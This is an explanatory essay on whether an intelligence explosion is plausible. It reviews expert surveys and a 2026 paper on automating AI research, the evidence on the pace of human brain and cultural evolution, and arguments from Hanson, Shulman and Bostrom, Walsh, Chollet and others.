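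Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both. A doctoral student said this might be hard to learn because most ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick those out. If so, an AI that writes code and runs experiments as well as any person could still leave researchers to choose which ideas to pursue, and that step would limit progress.

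Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail and their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement. An academic said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both environments could distort judgment. Companies have investors to impress and attract people who already believe in rapid progress, while academics may keep quiet about a view that could harm their careers. Company researchers have the advantage of seeing new systems first, but they can't tell from rapid progress alone whether it will speed up further.

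### What the September 2026 paper claims

The paper by Chan and colleagues shows how mainstream the subject has become in AI research. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic are also authors, as are an economist, a philosopher and several policy researchers.

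They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances "into months or less". They name the automation of AI research and development as the trigger, so AI would not first have to match people at most intellectual tasks. They think this work may well be automated before most other work, because it is largely digital, has many clear measures of success, and is worth a great deal to AI companies, which also have detailed records of how their staff do it. They describe a process of recursive self-improvement, in which each better AI system enlarges the research workforce. They concentrate on software because better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

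They write that AI is "on track" to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it, and they support this with the companies' own figures on how much of the work AI already does. They are less confident that this automation would cause an explosion, saying only that "preliminary evidence suggests that it could", and they don't give a probability.

They are also more confident about some obstacles than others. They think the evidence, including estimates of how strongly research effort feeds back into progress, suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, though they call the data limited. They find the evidence on computing power mixed. An explosion through software alone looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow, but nobody knows whether they do. They rely on a theoretical model for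 tasks that are hard to automate, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs that last three months or more, would delay progress.

The paper's urgency comes mostly from the stakes, so someone who gave an intelligence explosion a one-in-five chance could accept nearly all of its argument and still count as a sceptic in the surveys. The first survey question is the closest match to the paper, since it also assumes that AI is doing nearly all the research. A respondent who gave even odds on that question would not contradict the paper.

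### Are the proponents AI researchers?

Walsh has said that people who predict a singularity are usually not AI researchers. The idea's history partly supports him, since Good was a statistician, Vinge a mathematician and novelist, and Bostrom and Chalmers philosophers. But in 2016, the year of Walsh's paper, 29 percent of the AI researchers who answered the first survey question already rated the argument for an intelligence explosion likely or quite likely.

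His remark is no longer a good reason to dismiss the idea. Hinton, Bengio, Barto and Pachocki are AI researchers, and they have co-written a paper claiming that an intelligence explosion is possible and may be near. They do not say it is certain, so they are not proponents of a singularity in the strongest sense. Some of their co-authors work for companies that gain from high expectations of AI, but Barto's listed affiliation is a university, and the paper recommends that governments consider constraining the companies' research.

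The surveys up to 2023 support the statement that most AI researchers are not proponents, which is different from Walsh's statement but easy to confuse with it. Respondents answered those surveys before AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues say this was not yet happening even a year before their paper.

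## How human intelligence developed, and how fast

Both sides of the dispute rely on the same very uneven evidence about the past. Archaeologists have found several hundred thousand hand-axes, but only two skulls give the brain size of the earliest hominins (members of the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage).

| Event | Approximate date | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | 600 million years ago | Nerves rarely fossilize, so this could be wrong by tens of millions of years |
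| Split from chimpanzees | 7–5 million years ago | Few fossils survive from this period |
| First known stone tools | 3.3 million years ago | Older tools probably exist |
| First known hand-axes | 1.76 million years ago | Hominins kept making them until 300,000–200,000 years ago |
| First tools too complex for one inventor | 600,000 years ago | A different test gives 2 million years |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000–230,000 years ago | Researchers disagree about which skulls count |
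| First symbolic artefacts | 140,000–100,000 years ago | Such objects are common only after 45,000 years ago |
| Farming | 12,000–10,000 years ago | It began separately in several regions |
| Writing | 5,300 years ago | Older counting marks are hard to tell from writing |
| Industry | 250 years ago | It grew gradually and at first mostly in Britain |

The date range for the human split from chimpanzees comes from *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025). *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) uses a slightly earlier date, 7.43 million years ago. By either estimate, hominins have existed for only about the last 1 percent of the time since the first nervous systems. Before hominins appeared, animals could already see, remember and live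 in groups.

A "first known" date is a minimum age. The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, but Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, thinks hominins almost certainly made stone tools earlier. He extrapolates statistically from the ages of known sites to estimate that hominins first deliberately flaked stone about 3.9 million years ago, although he warns that this figure looks more precise than the dates it is based on.

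The starting date for *Homo sapiens* depends on which anatomical features define the species. Many researchers include the skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which are about 300,000 years old. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) excludes them and begins with a fossil from Omo in Ethiopia, about 230,000 years old.

### Seven million years of brain growth

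Tattersall and colleagues also list average brain volumes, which researchers estimate from the space inside fossil skulls.

| Group | Approximate age | Average brain volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.6 million years | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years | 1,227 ml | 6 |
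| *Homo sapiens*, late Palaeolithic | tens of thousands of years | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | – | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

The round figure given for the earliest hominins as a whole is 350 ml. Brain volume rose to 1,499 ml by the late Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, which is an increase by a factor of 1,499 / 350 = 4.28. Since log₂ 4.28 = 2.1, it doubled 2.1 times in about seven million years, or once every 7 / 2.1 = 3.3 million years on average. Starting values of 300 and 370 ml give doubling times of 3.0 and 3.5 million years, so the result doesn't depend much on the few early skulls.

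Brain growth was slower than the average at first and much faster later. Between the earliest hominins and *Australopithecus afarensis*, brains grew at a rate that would have taken about ten million years to double their size. From *afarensis* to the late Palaeolithic, the doubling time was about two million years, and more than nine-tenths of the total increase came in this second period. Some of the increase simply came with larger bodies.

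Even if brain size doubled every two million years, a brain of 1,000 ml would gain less than a hundredth of a millilitre per 25-year generation. But evolution can change brains much faster than that. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined data from fourteen studies and estimated that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, almost exactly what biologists measure in living species. If the standard deviation was about 100 ml, that is 15 ml per generation, enough to add a full litre in under 70 generations if every change had been an increase. The estimate is indirect, because the fossils are far more than one generation apart, but it suggests that brains grew slowly because increases were mostly offset by decreases, not because each change was tiny.

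Gingerich also found that growth came in phases. Brain size stayed roughly level from about 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, was level again until 700,000 years ago, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago.

### Growth within species or jumps between them

Brains could have grown gradually within each species, or each species could have kept the same brain size until a larger-brained one replaced it. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested these possibilities in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, using 285 fossils of known brain volume. They also needed each fossil's age, species and body mass, which are often uncertain, and 184 of the fossils had no body mass estimate.

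They dealt with this by building 1,000 versions of the data. In each version, they drew every fossil's age at random from its possible range, filled in any missing body mass from the range known for its species, and, where experts disagree about which species a fossil belongs to, chose at random among those proposed. They combined these versions with 1,000 possible family trees so that the result would not depend on any single guess about ancestry.

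Püschel and colleagues' statistical model separates the average age of a species from how much earlier or later than that average each individual lived. Later members of a species had larger brains than earlier ones, while the age of the species made no significant difference once the model allowed for body mass. If brains had grown only by jumps between species, we would expect the opposite. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not predict brain size either. Later species did tend to have larger brains, but growth within species could account for that.

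Brain size also increased faster in later species. The increase was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. Miller and colleagues had already found an acceleration when they compared whole species. Püschel and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with feedback between brains and culture, in which larger brains made better tools or language possible, which made larger brains more useful. Such feedback would have sped up brain growth, although brain size still took millions of years to double. Püschel and colleagues also infer that selection pressure for larger brains, meaning how much brain size affected a hominin's number of surviving offspring, varied between species and periods.

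A year earlier, Tattersall and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They see no consistent growth in African skulls between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, followed by a clear increase when *Homo heidelbergensis* appeared. In their view, most increases came with new species. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* similarly describes an 80 percent jump when *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.9 million years ago, on top of a gradual trend.

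Whether brains appear to have grown within species or jumped in size between them depends heavily on how researchers sort skulls into species. In Java, for example, the later skulls of *Homo erectus* are larger than the earlier ones, which looks like growth within a species. If the youngest, from Ngandong, belong to a separate species, the same skulls show a jump. Püschel and colleagues got essentially the same result with several alternative classifications, which is a good reason to prefer their conclusion, although those classifications could all be wrong. Their finding is also compatible with Gingerich's phases, because growth within species need not have been steady.

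Brain growth was not universal. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores about 100,000 years ago, had a brain of only about 430 ml, yet it made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The brains of *Australopithecus* and its close relatives also stayed about the same size long after toolmaking began, as Tattersall and colleagues point out.

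### A million and a half years of hand-axes

The oldest widespread stone tools were sharp flakes that hominins struck from a larger stone. About 1.76 million years ago, some hominins began to make hand-axes, shaped on both sides into a point or an oval. Hominins were still making recognizably similar ones 1.5 million years later, from South Africa to England and India. Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016), in *The acheulean handaxe*, put this span at roughly a hundred thousand generations.

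Corbey and colleagues doubt that hominins could have copied hand-axes from one another for so long with so little change. In experiments, people who copy an object typically get its size wrong by 3 to 5 percent, and the errors build up. If random errors of 3 percent had gone uncorrected, a hand-axe at the end of a line of 10,000 copies would typically have been about twenty times too large or too small. Corbey and colleagues therefore suggest that hand-axe making was partly genetic, like the songs of some birds. They reject the simpler explanation that the shape stayed the same because it worked, arguing that copying errors would have built up anyway. This argument seems to overlook that a toolmaker who found a hand-axe too heavy could make the next one smaller. They admit that nearly all archaeologists think hominins learned the skill from each other.

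Technology also changed more during this period than the hand-axes suggest. Hand-axes became thinner and more symmetrical, and Key lists bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, definite use of fire by 780,000 years ago, and wooden spears and structures by 400,000 years ago. These inventions were still hundreds of thousands of years apart.

### When tools became too complex for one inventor

Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no one could have invented it alone. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date its origin by counting the steps needed to make a tool. They compared 62 ways of making stone tools, from 57 sites, with what toolmakers can achieve without inherited knowledge. They estimated this baseline from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates,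 experiments with inexperienced human toolmakers, and stones struck at random.

| Tools | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| 3.3–1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million–600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

The range for the oldest tools comes from ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*, and the others come from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). The tools clearly exceed the baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. The last row covers everything from then on, so toolmakers 600,000 years ago may not have used 18 steps.

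The estimated date for the start of cumulative culture depends on what the stone tools are compared with. In his doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) compared 1,197 collections of stone tools with primate tools and random flaking, and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. The later study also compared the tools with those of human beginners, a harder standard, which probably explains much of the difference in dates. Paige was less sure when technology began to accumulate faster. The best-supported dates fell within the last million years, but errors in dating sites and the large number of recent sites could have affected them.

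These tests date when inherited knowledge became necessary, but hominins may have copied simpler tools from each other long before then. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins forgot how to make stone tools and later started again. Copying would produce such a record, but so would frequent reinvention, which *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* defends as possible for early tools.

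Later tools made of several parts are stronger evidence of cumulative culture. To make a stone-tipped spear, someone has to shape the point, prepare the shaft and often make an adhesive before putting them together. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites such tools as evidence that cumulative culture began between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, which fits Paige and Perreault's date.

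### The dispute over "behavioural modernity"

Archaeologists use "behavioural modernity" for behaviour that seems characteristic of recent humans, such as making ornaments and art, planning far ahead and using symbols. Many once thought that it appeared suddenly about 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, because figurines and cave paintings become common in Europe soon afterwards. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change in the brain caused it. In 2000, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that it seemed sudden only because researchers had focused too much on Europe, and that the same kinds of behaviour had appeared one by one in Africa over more than 200,000 years.

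Later finds in Africa have made it hard to defend the European date as the beginning. Archaeologists have found shell beads in Morocco that are roughly 140,000 years old, and engraved ochre, a red mineral pigment, in South Africa that is well over 50,000 years old. Key describes finely made stone points from southern Africa that date from 77,000 to 70,000 years ago.

Tattersall and colleagues still believe in a sudden change, but they date it to about 100,000 years ago and don't think it needed a new gene. In their account, *Homo sapiens* had a brain capable of language by about 230,000 years ago but had no language until somebody invented it, much as the ancestors of birds had feathers before they could fly. The invention then spread quickly among people who already had the brain for it. This explains the long delay between modern anatomy and symbolic objects. But language leaves no fossils,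 and a rapid spread is hard to distinguish from a slow one that only later led people to make durable objects.

Colagè and d'Errico favour a slow build-up. They listed 103 kinds of Stone Age behaviour from the last 3.3 million years and judged what learning each one required, such as watching from a distance or repeated lessons from an expert. They concluded that hominins could explain things openly to each other, perhaps with gestures and some speech, by at least 600,000 years ago. Although their account is gradual, they still call the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago a "crucial tipping point" for modern language. They acknowledge that they had to judge the difficulty of ancient skills from the viewpoint of modern archaeologists.

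Surviving artefacts can mislead both sides. Colagè and d'Errico cite work by Stibbard-Hawkes on present-day African foragers, whose behaviour is fully modern but who leave few lasting symbolic objects. A lack of beads therefore does not prove a lack of symbolic thought. They also cite Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who tested whether symbolic objects become common after 45,000 years ago only because recent objects survive better, and concluded that the increase was real.

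Most plausibly, the abilities came first and people used them more intensively later, as groups grew larger or had more contact with one another. A sudden genetic change 50,000 years ago is the least plausible explanation. Some African populations had largely separated from others more than 100,000 years ago, yet people in all living populations can learn language and use symbols. A mutation that arose after the separation would have had to spread to all of them.

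### Genes behind human thought

No single genetic change appears to have been decisive for human intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA, and most of these differences have no known effect. Tattersall and colleagues note that most traits depend on many genes and that most genes affect several traits, so a change that helps the brain may do harm elsewhere.

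FOXP2 was once the most promising candidate. People with a damaged copy of this gene have severe trouble speaking, and its protein differs between humans and chimpanzees in two places. In 2002, geneticists inferred that the human version had spread within the last 200,000 years, about when language might have appeared. But Neanderthals turned out to have the same two changes, and in 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues found no sign of a recent spread in a more varied sample of people.

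Another gene, ARHGAP11B, exists in humans but not in chimpanzees. When researchers added it to marmoset fetuses, the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) grew larger and more folded. This is strong evidence that the gene affects brain growth, though nobody has shown that it makes an animal more intelligent. Neanderthals had the gene too, so it can't explain differences between them and *Homo sapiens*.

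Studies of living people also show how many genes can affect a complex trait. Among about three million people, Aysu Okbay and colleagues found nearly 4,000 genetic variants associated with years of schooling, almost all with tiny effects. However, years of schooling is a very indirect measure of ability, and differences among living people may have other causes than differences between humans and chimpanzees.

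Genes and culture also changed each other. Key describes how cutting food with stone tools reduced the need to chew, which allowed teeth and jaws to shrink over generations and made later generations more dependent on tools. In the best-known example, which is recent, natural selection favoured people who could digest milk as adults in several populations that kept dairy animals. Dairying came first, and the genetic change spread within a few thousand years.

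### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson looked for changes in the speed of growth by fitting curves to estimates of world output, which he calls world product, over two million years. For most of prehistory, these estimates are little more than estimates of population. Hanson found that three periods, or "modes", of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time, fit the estimates well. Bostrom later quoted these doubling times in *Superintelligence*.

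| Mode | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

World product has not yet doubled in as little as 6.3 years. In Hanson's fit, industry is still replacing farming, and 6.3 years is the doubling time the economy would approach as that change finished. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) gave a doubling time of 15 years for the actual economy. By that figure, growth became sixty times faster in the move from farming to industry, while the fitted figures make each new mode more than a hundred times faster than the last. He suggested that a still faster mode might follow within a century, but in the 2000 paper he called the evidence for this weak.

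The same history can also look like hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output since the year 1, based on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. The first took about 1,000 years, the second 600, the third 200 and the fourth 100. Two doublings of about 40 years each followed, then one of 20 years and one of 15, which ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took longer still. Output grew roughly hyperbolically for most of two thousand years and then stopped accelerating.

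Critics doubt that the early figures can show which description is right. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calls DeLong's early estimates of income per person crude, and notes that Hanson himself had complained about the population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. A commenter on the forum post *does economic history point toward a singularity* wrote that the data are "so bad" that elaborate mathematics may be no more informative than an ordinary argument. An error that a historian could easily make would completely change the apparent trend. If output in the year 1 was twice the usual estimate, for instance, there was no growth over the next thousand years. If it was half the estimate, output doubled twice in that time, about once every 500 years.

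The problem is worse for foraging. A few uncertain estimates spread over two million years can't show whether population grew steadily or repeatedly rose and crashed, so there is very little evidence for a foraging "mode" with a constant doubling time.

The average pace is more certain. Hanson estimates that world product grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode. Growth by a factor of 300 is about 8.2 doublings, or one every 240,000 years. If the true factor was ten times larger, there were 11.6 doublings, or one every 170,000 years. That difference is small compared with the next change in doubling time, from hundreds of thousands of years to about a thousand. The contrast between the three ways of life therefore holds despite the criticism, but it remains uncertain whether each had its own steady pace, with a sharp change between them.

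### Faster output with no larger brains

Output grew about 500-fold between the year 1 and 1995, according to the doublings in *Hyperbolic growth*. The human brain would have grown by only about 0.04 percent in that time at its average rate over the previous seven million years. Instead, it has probably shrunk since the late Palaeolithic. The averages given by Tattersall and colleagues fall from 1,499 ml, based on only 29 skulls, to 1,330 ml, a drop of 11 percent. (They report 12.7 percent because they divide by the modern figure.) They suggest that symbolic thought needed less brain tissue than older ways of thinking, but this is speculation.

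Anatomy therefore changed slowly, especially brain size, which took millions of years to double even during its fastest long period of growth. Culture and output also changed slowly for most of hominin history before speeding up. By Paige and Perreault's date, cumulative culture began nearly 600,000 years before farming. Farming began about 6,000 years before writing, and writing about 5,000 years before industry. Output has doubled several times in the 250 years since.

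Brain size is an imperfect guide to what changed in the meantime. A skull preserves the volume and rough outline of a brain but none of its wiring, so fossils can't show that people 100,000 years ago could think in all the ways people do now. Human genes have also kept changing, which is why many adults can now digest milk. But the largest increases in output came within the last three centuries, or about a dozen generations, during which human anatomy barely changed.

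## The argument from slow evolution, premise by premise

People who doubt that human-level AI would be a tipping point draw two arguments from this record. One is based on how long evolution took to produce human intelligence, and the other on how little humans have raised their own intelligence since.

The argument from evolution's pace needs roughly these premises:

1. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human intelligence.
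2. It took that long because intelligence is hard to raise.
3. Going well beyond human intelligence is at least as hard as reaching it was.
4. Therefore, the next step will also be slow.

The argument from human history starts at the human level:

1. Humans have had human-level intelligence for some 300,000 years.
2. In all that time, they have not quickly made themselves more intelligent.
3. A machine that merely matches humans would have no better means of raising its intelligence than they had.
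4. Therefore, such a machine need not quickly raise its intelligence either.

The argument from evolution's pace ends in a forecast. The argument from human history is much easier to defend, because it concludes only that human-level intelligence does not always lead to rapid self-improvement, and humans are a case where it did not. Researchers dispute the figure of 300,000 years, but even 100,000 years would be long enough to support this conclusion. To apply to machines, however, the argument also needs the premise that they would be no better placed to improve themselves than humans were, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

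### Why evolution took so long

How long a search takes depends on the searcher as well as the problem. In evolution, mutations arise at random, whatever the animal needs, and those that happen to help it leave more offspring tend to spread. Shulman and Bostrom explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that this is a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It also doesn't exploit the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects, so a hundred failures of one kind of mutation don't make another of that kind any less likely to arise.

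Blind variation can also get stuck where every small change makes an animal worse off, even though a large change would make it better off. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Natural selection never produced animals with wheels or steel bones because no series of small, useful changes leads to them. Engineers, however, build cars and skyscrapers.

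Evolution is also slow because animals take time to grow up and breed. At 25 years per generation, 300,000 years is 12,000 generations. An AI company that trained a new version of its system every month would need 1,000 years to produce as many versions, and each generation in evolution included many individuals, each a separate trial. So shorter cycles alone wouldn't make engineers fast enough. They also have to choose better changes, which they can do if they understand roughly why the last version failed.

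Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, which often isn't intelligence. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefit. The adult human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to become useful. Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the coevolution of parasites and immune systems. Gingerich's estimate that increases in brain size were mostly offset by decreases fits this explanation, since a larger brain would often have been a net disadvantage. AI companies need energy too, but they can build another power station, while a hominin whose brain used more energy had to find more food.

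### What it would take to rerun evolution

Shulman and Bostrom examined an optimistic argument from Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers could probably do so before long. One way would be to rerun evolution on computers, so Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power that would take.

They counted nerve cells, because testing a simulated animal's intelligence means simulating its brain. About 10^19 insects are alive at any one time. If each had the 100,000 nerve cells of a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect nerve cells. They multiplied this by ten to include all other animals. A very simple model of a nerve cell needs about 1,000 calculations per second. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year requires running the simulation a billion times faster, so the total is 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37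 calculations per second. To allow for simpler and more detailed models, they gave a range from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16.

Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste by selecting directly for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation this would save, but thought it might be 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten. Saving 25 would reduce 10^37 to 10^12, which an ordinary computer can manage, while saving 5 would leave 10^32, far beyond all the computers on Earth. Evolution also had one advantage over engineers, a ready-made, realistic world in which to test animals. The premise that evolution was slow because intelligence is hard to raise has therefore been neither proven nor disproven.

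Engineers have since made rapid progress in AI without rerunning evolution. But they trained their systems largely on text written by people, so they started from what evolution and culture had already produced. This probably helps more with reaching human level than with going beyond it, because there is no text by superhuman minds to train on. Going beyond human level could therefore be the harder step, though evolution's slowness is poor evidence for that.

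### Only successful planets have observers

Another difficulty is that we can see evolution's results on only one planet. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with a case where only one in 10^1000 does. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did, so they would see intelligence on their own planet in either case. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. It weakens the optimists' case, since evolution's success on Earth can't by itself show that intelligence is easy to produce.

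The same effect makes evolution's pace a poor guide to difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom quote Hanson's analogy about picking locks. In a simplified version, burglars have one hour to open three locks in a row by trial and error. Each lock would normally take far longer than an hour, and we hear only from the burglars who succeed. On average, their locks took about fifteen minutes each, with fifteen minutes left over. These averages are almost the same whether a lock normally takes ten hours or a million years.

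A nearly impossible step might have taken a few hundred million years on one very lucky planet. People who think intelligence is hard to produce may welcome this, because the problem could then be even harder than the record suggests. But it also means they can't use the time evolution took to predict how long the next step will take.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. One person learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group that exists. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 percent chance if it landed tails, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of heads. The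 Self-Indication Assumption adds that her existence makes it more likely that many people exist. Tails produces a hundred times as many people, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

If we use the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is no evidence that it evolves easily, because all observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens. If we add the Self-Indication Assumption, we should be almost certain that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, since otherwise there would be far fewer observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. The Self-Indication Assumption also implies that if there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that they exist.

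### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Other intelligent animals give less biased evidence, because an observer must have intelligent ancestors but does not need to share a planet with other animals that evolved intelligence separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became impressively intelligent on separate branches from ours. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to reach food, without training.

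This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is not extremely hard. It is weaker evidence about how hard the whole route to human intelligence was. An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution could never have extended to the human level. All these animals also inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have needed enormous luck to evolve.

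The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the age of the Earth. The planet is about 4.5 billion years old and may support life for roughly another 1.1 billion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than it did here, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if the usual time matched the period in which a planet can support life. Carter therefore thought that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than that period allows, so most planets like Earth never produce it.

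However, if there were many such "hard steps", each normally taking longer than a planet can support life, the few planets that completed them all would usually do so shortly before becoming uninhabitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n, so the share of these planets that finish as early as Earth did is about (4.5/5.6)^n. That is 80 percent for one step, about a fifth for seven steps, and only about 1 percent for twenty. A long series of hard steps is therefore unlikely, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one happened after the human lineage split from the chimpanzee lineage.

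| Evidence | What it suggests about how hard intelligence is to produce |
|---|---|
| Natural selection is wasteful | It could be much easier for engineers, by an unknown amount |
| Only successful planets have observers | It could be much harder than it looks from Earth |
| Octopuses, crows and elephants became intelligent separately | Producing a clever animal from a simple nervous system is probably not extremely hard |
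| Humans appeared late in the Earth's habitable life | At least one step may have needed great luck |
| The Earth still has about a billion habitable years left | There were probably few such steps, and at most one was recent |

All of this evidence concerns how hard it was to reach human intelligence. Going further could be harder or easier, and we can't tell which from the table. The argument from human history is more relevant because it concerns creatures that had already reached the human level.

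### Doing a task and getting better at it

Walsh defends the argument from human history by distinguishing the intelligence to do a task from the ability to improve that intelligence. He calls this the "meta-intelligence" argument and considers it one of his strongest. For example, a program may use machine learning to get better at understanding texts without being able to improve the learning method itself. By the time he wrote, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, mainly through more data and larger networks, but this had not led to better deep learning in turn. People still had to work out every improvement to its methods.

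Walsh was replying to Chalmers, who divides the path to superintelligence into stages. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers expected AI+ within decades of AI. He thought that if machine learning produced the AI, "we" would soon be able to improve the learning method. Walsh fairly objects that progress in learning methods has been neither especially fast nor easy. But Chalmers's "we" can include human engineers, so the step from AI to AI+ does not require a machine that improves itself.

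Walsh also points out that people find it much easier to learn a particular task than to become better at learning in general. IQ scores have risen over the last century, not counting the adjustments test designers make to keep the average the same. This rise, called the Flynn effect, has been slow, and Walsh says that raising one's own IQ is still about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago. He suggests that electronic brains might struggle in the same way.

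The rise in IQ scores over the past century, known as the Flynn effect, supports the premise that humans have not quickly made themselves more intelligent, but it is weak evidence about machines. Human genes can't have changed much in that time, so most of the rise presumably came from schooling, health and other living conditions. People improved the environment in which brains develop without changing the brain's design, whereas AI engineers can also change the design of their systems.

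Walsh's distinction also matters less when the task is AI research. Playing chess well and writing a better chess program are different skills, but a machine that does AI research well is already helping to improve AI. Such machines were mostly hypothetical in 2016, but AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. The distinction still shows why human-level intelligence in general isn't enough. Most people have it and couldn't improve a learning method, and the same could be true of a machine that matched them.

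### Improvement by a whole civilization

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras neural network software, denied that individual minds improve themselves at all. His 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky quotes at length in his MIRI reply, describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago probably spoke a single language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. That person could achieve far less than a gifted person today with an equally good brain.

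Chollet attributes the improvement since then to civilization, with its books, mathematics, computers and science. He expects civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI, and he thinks such an AI could not build a greater AI by itself, just as one person could not. In his view, recursive improvement has been going on for a long time, and better brains would not change it much.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar view in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". As Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang questioned the fear that programs will design better and better versions of themselves without end. He thinks recursive self-improvement does happen, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole". That wording comes from *Until Its Time Comes*, a response that mostly agrees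 with him on this point. The writer Ramez Naam goes further in a passage quoted in *When Machines Improve Machines*, writing that greater-than-human intelligences already exist all around us and advance science in ways that individual people cannot.

These writers are right that no early human, however intelligent, could have built a computer alone. But their view changes the meaning of the premise that humans have not quickly made themselves more intelligent. The premise is true only of what one person can do with an unaided brain. What a civilization can do has grown enormously, and much faster in recent centuries than before. If civilization is what improves itself, humans have improved recursively, very slowly at first and then faster. A machine would also join that civilization at its present stage, with computers and scientific methods already in place.

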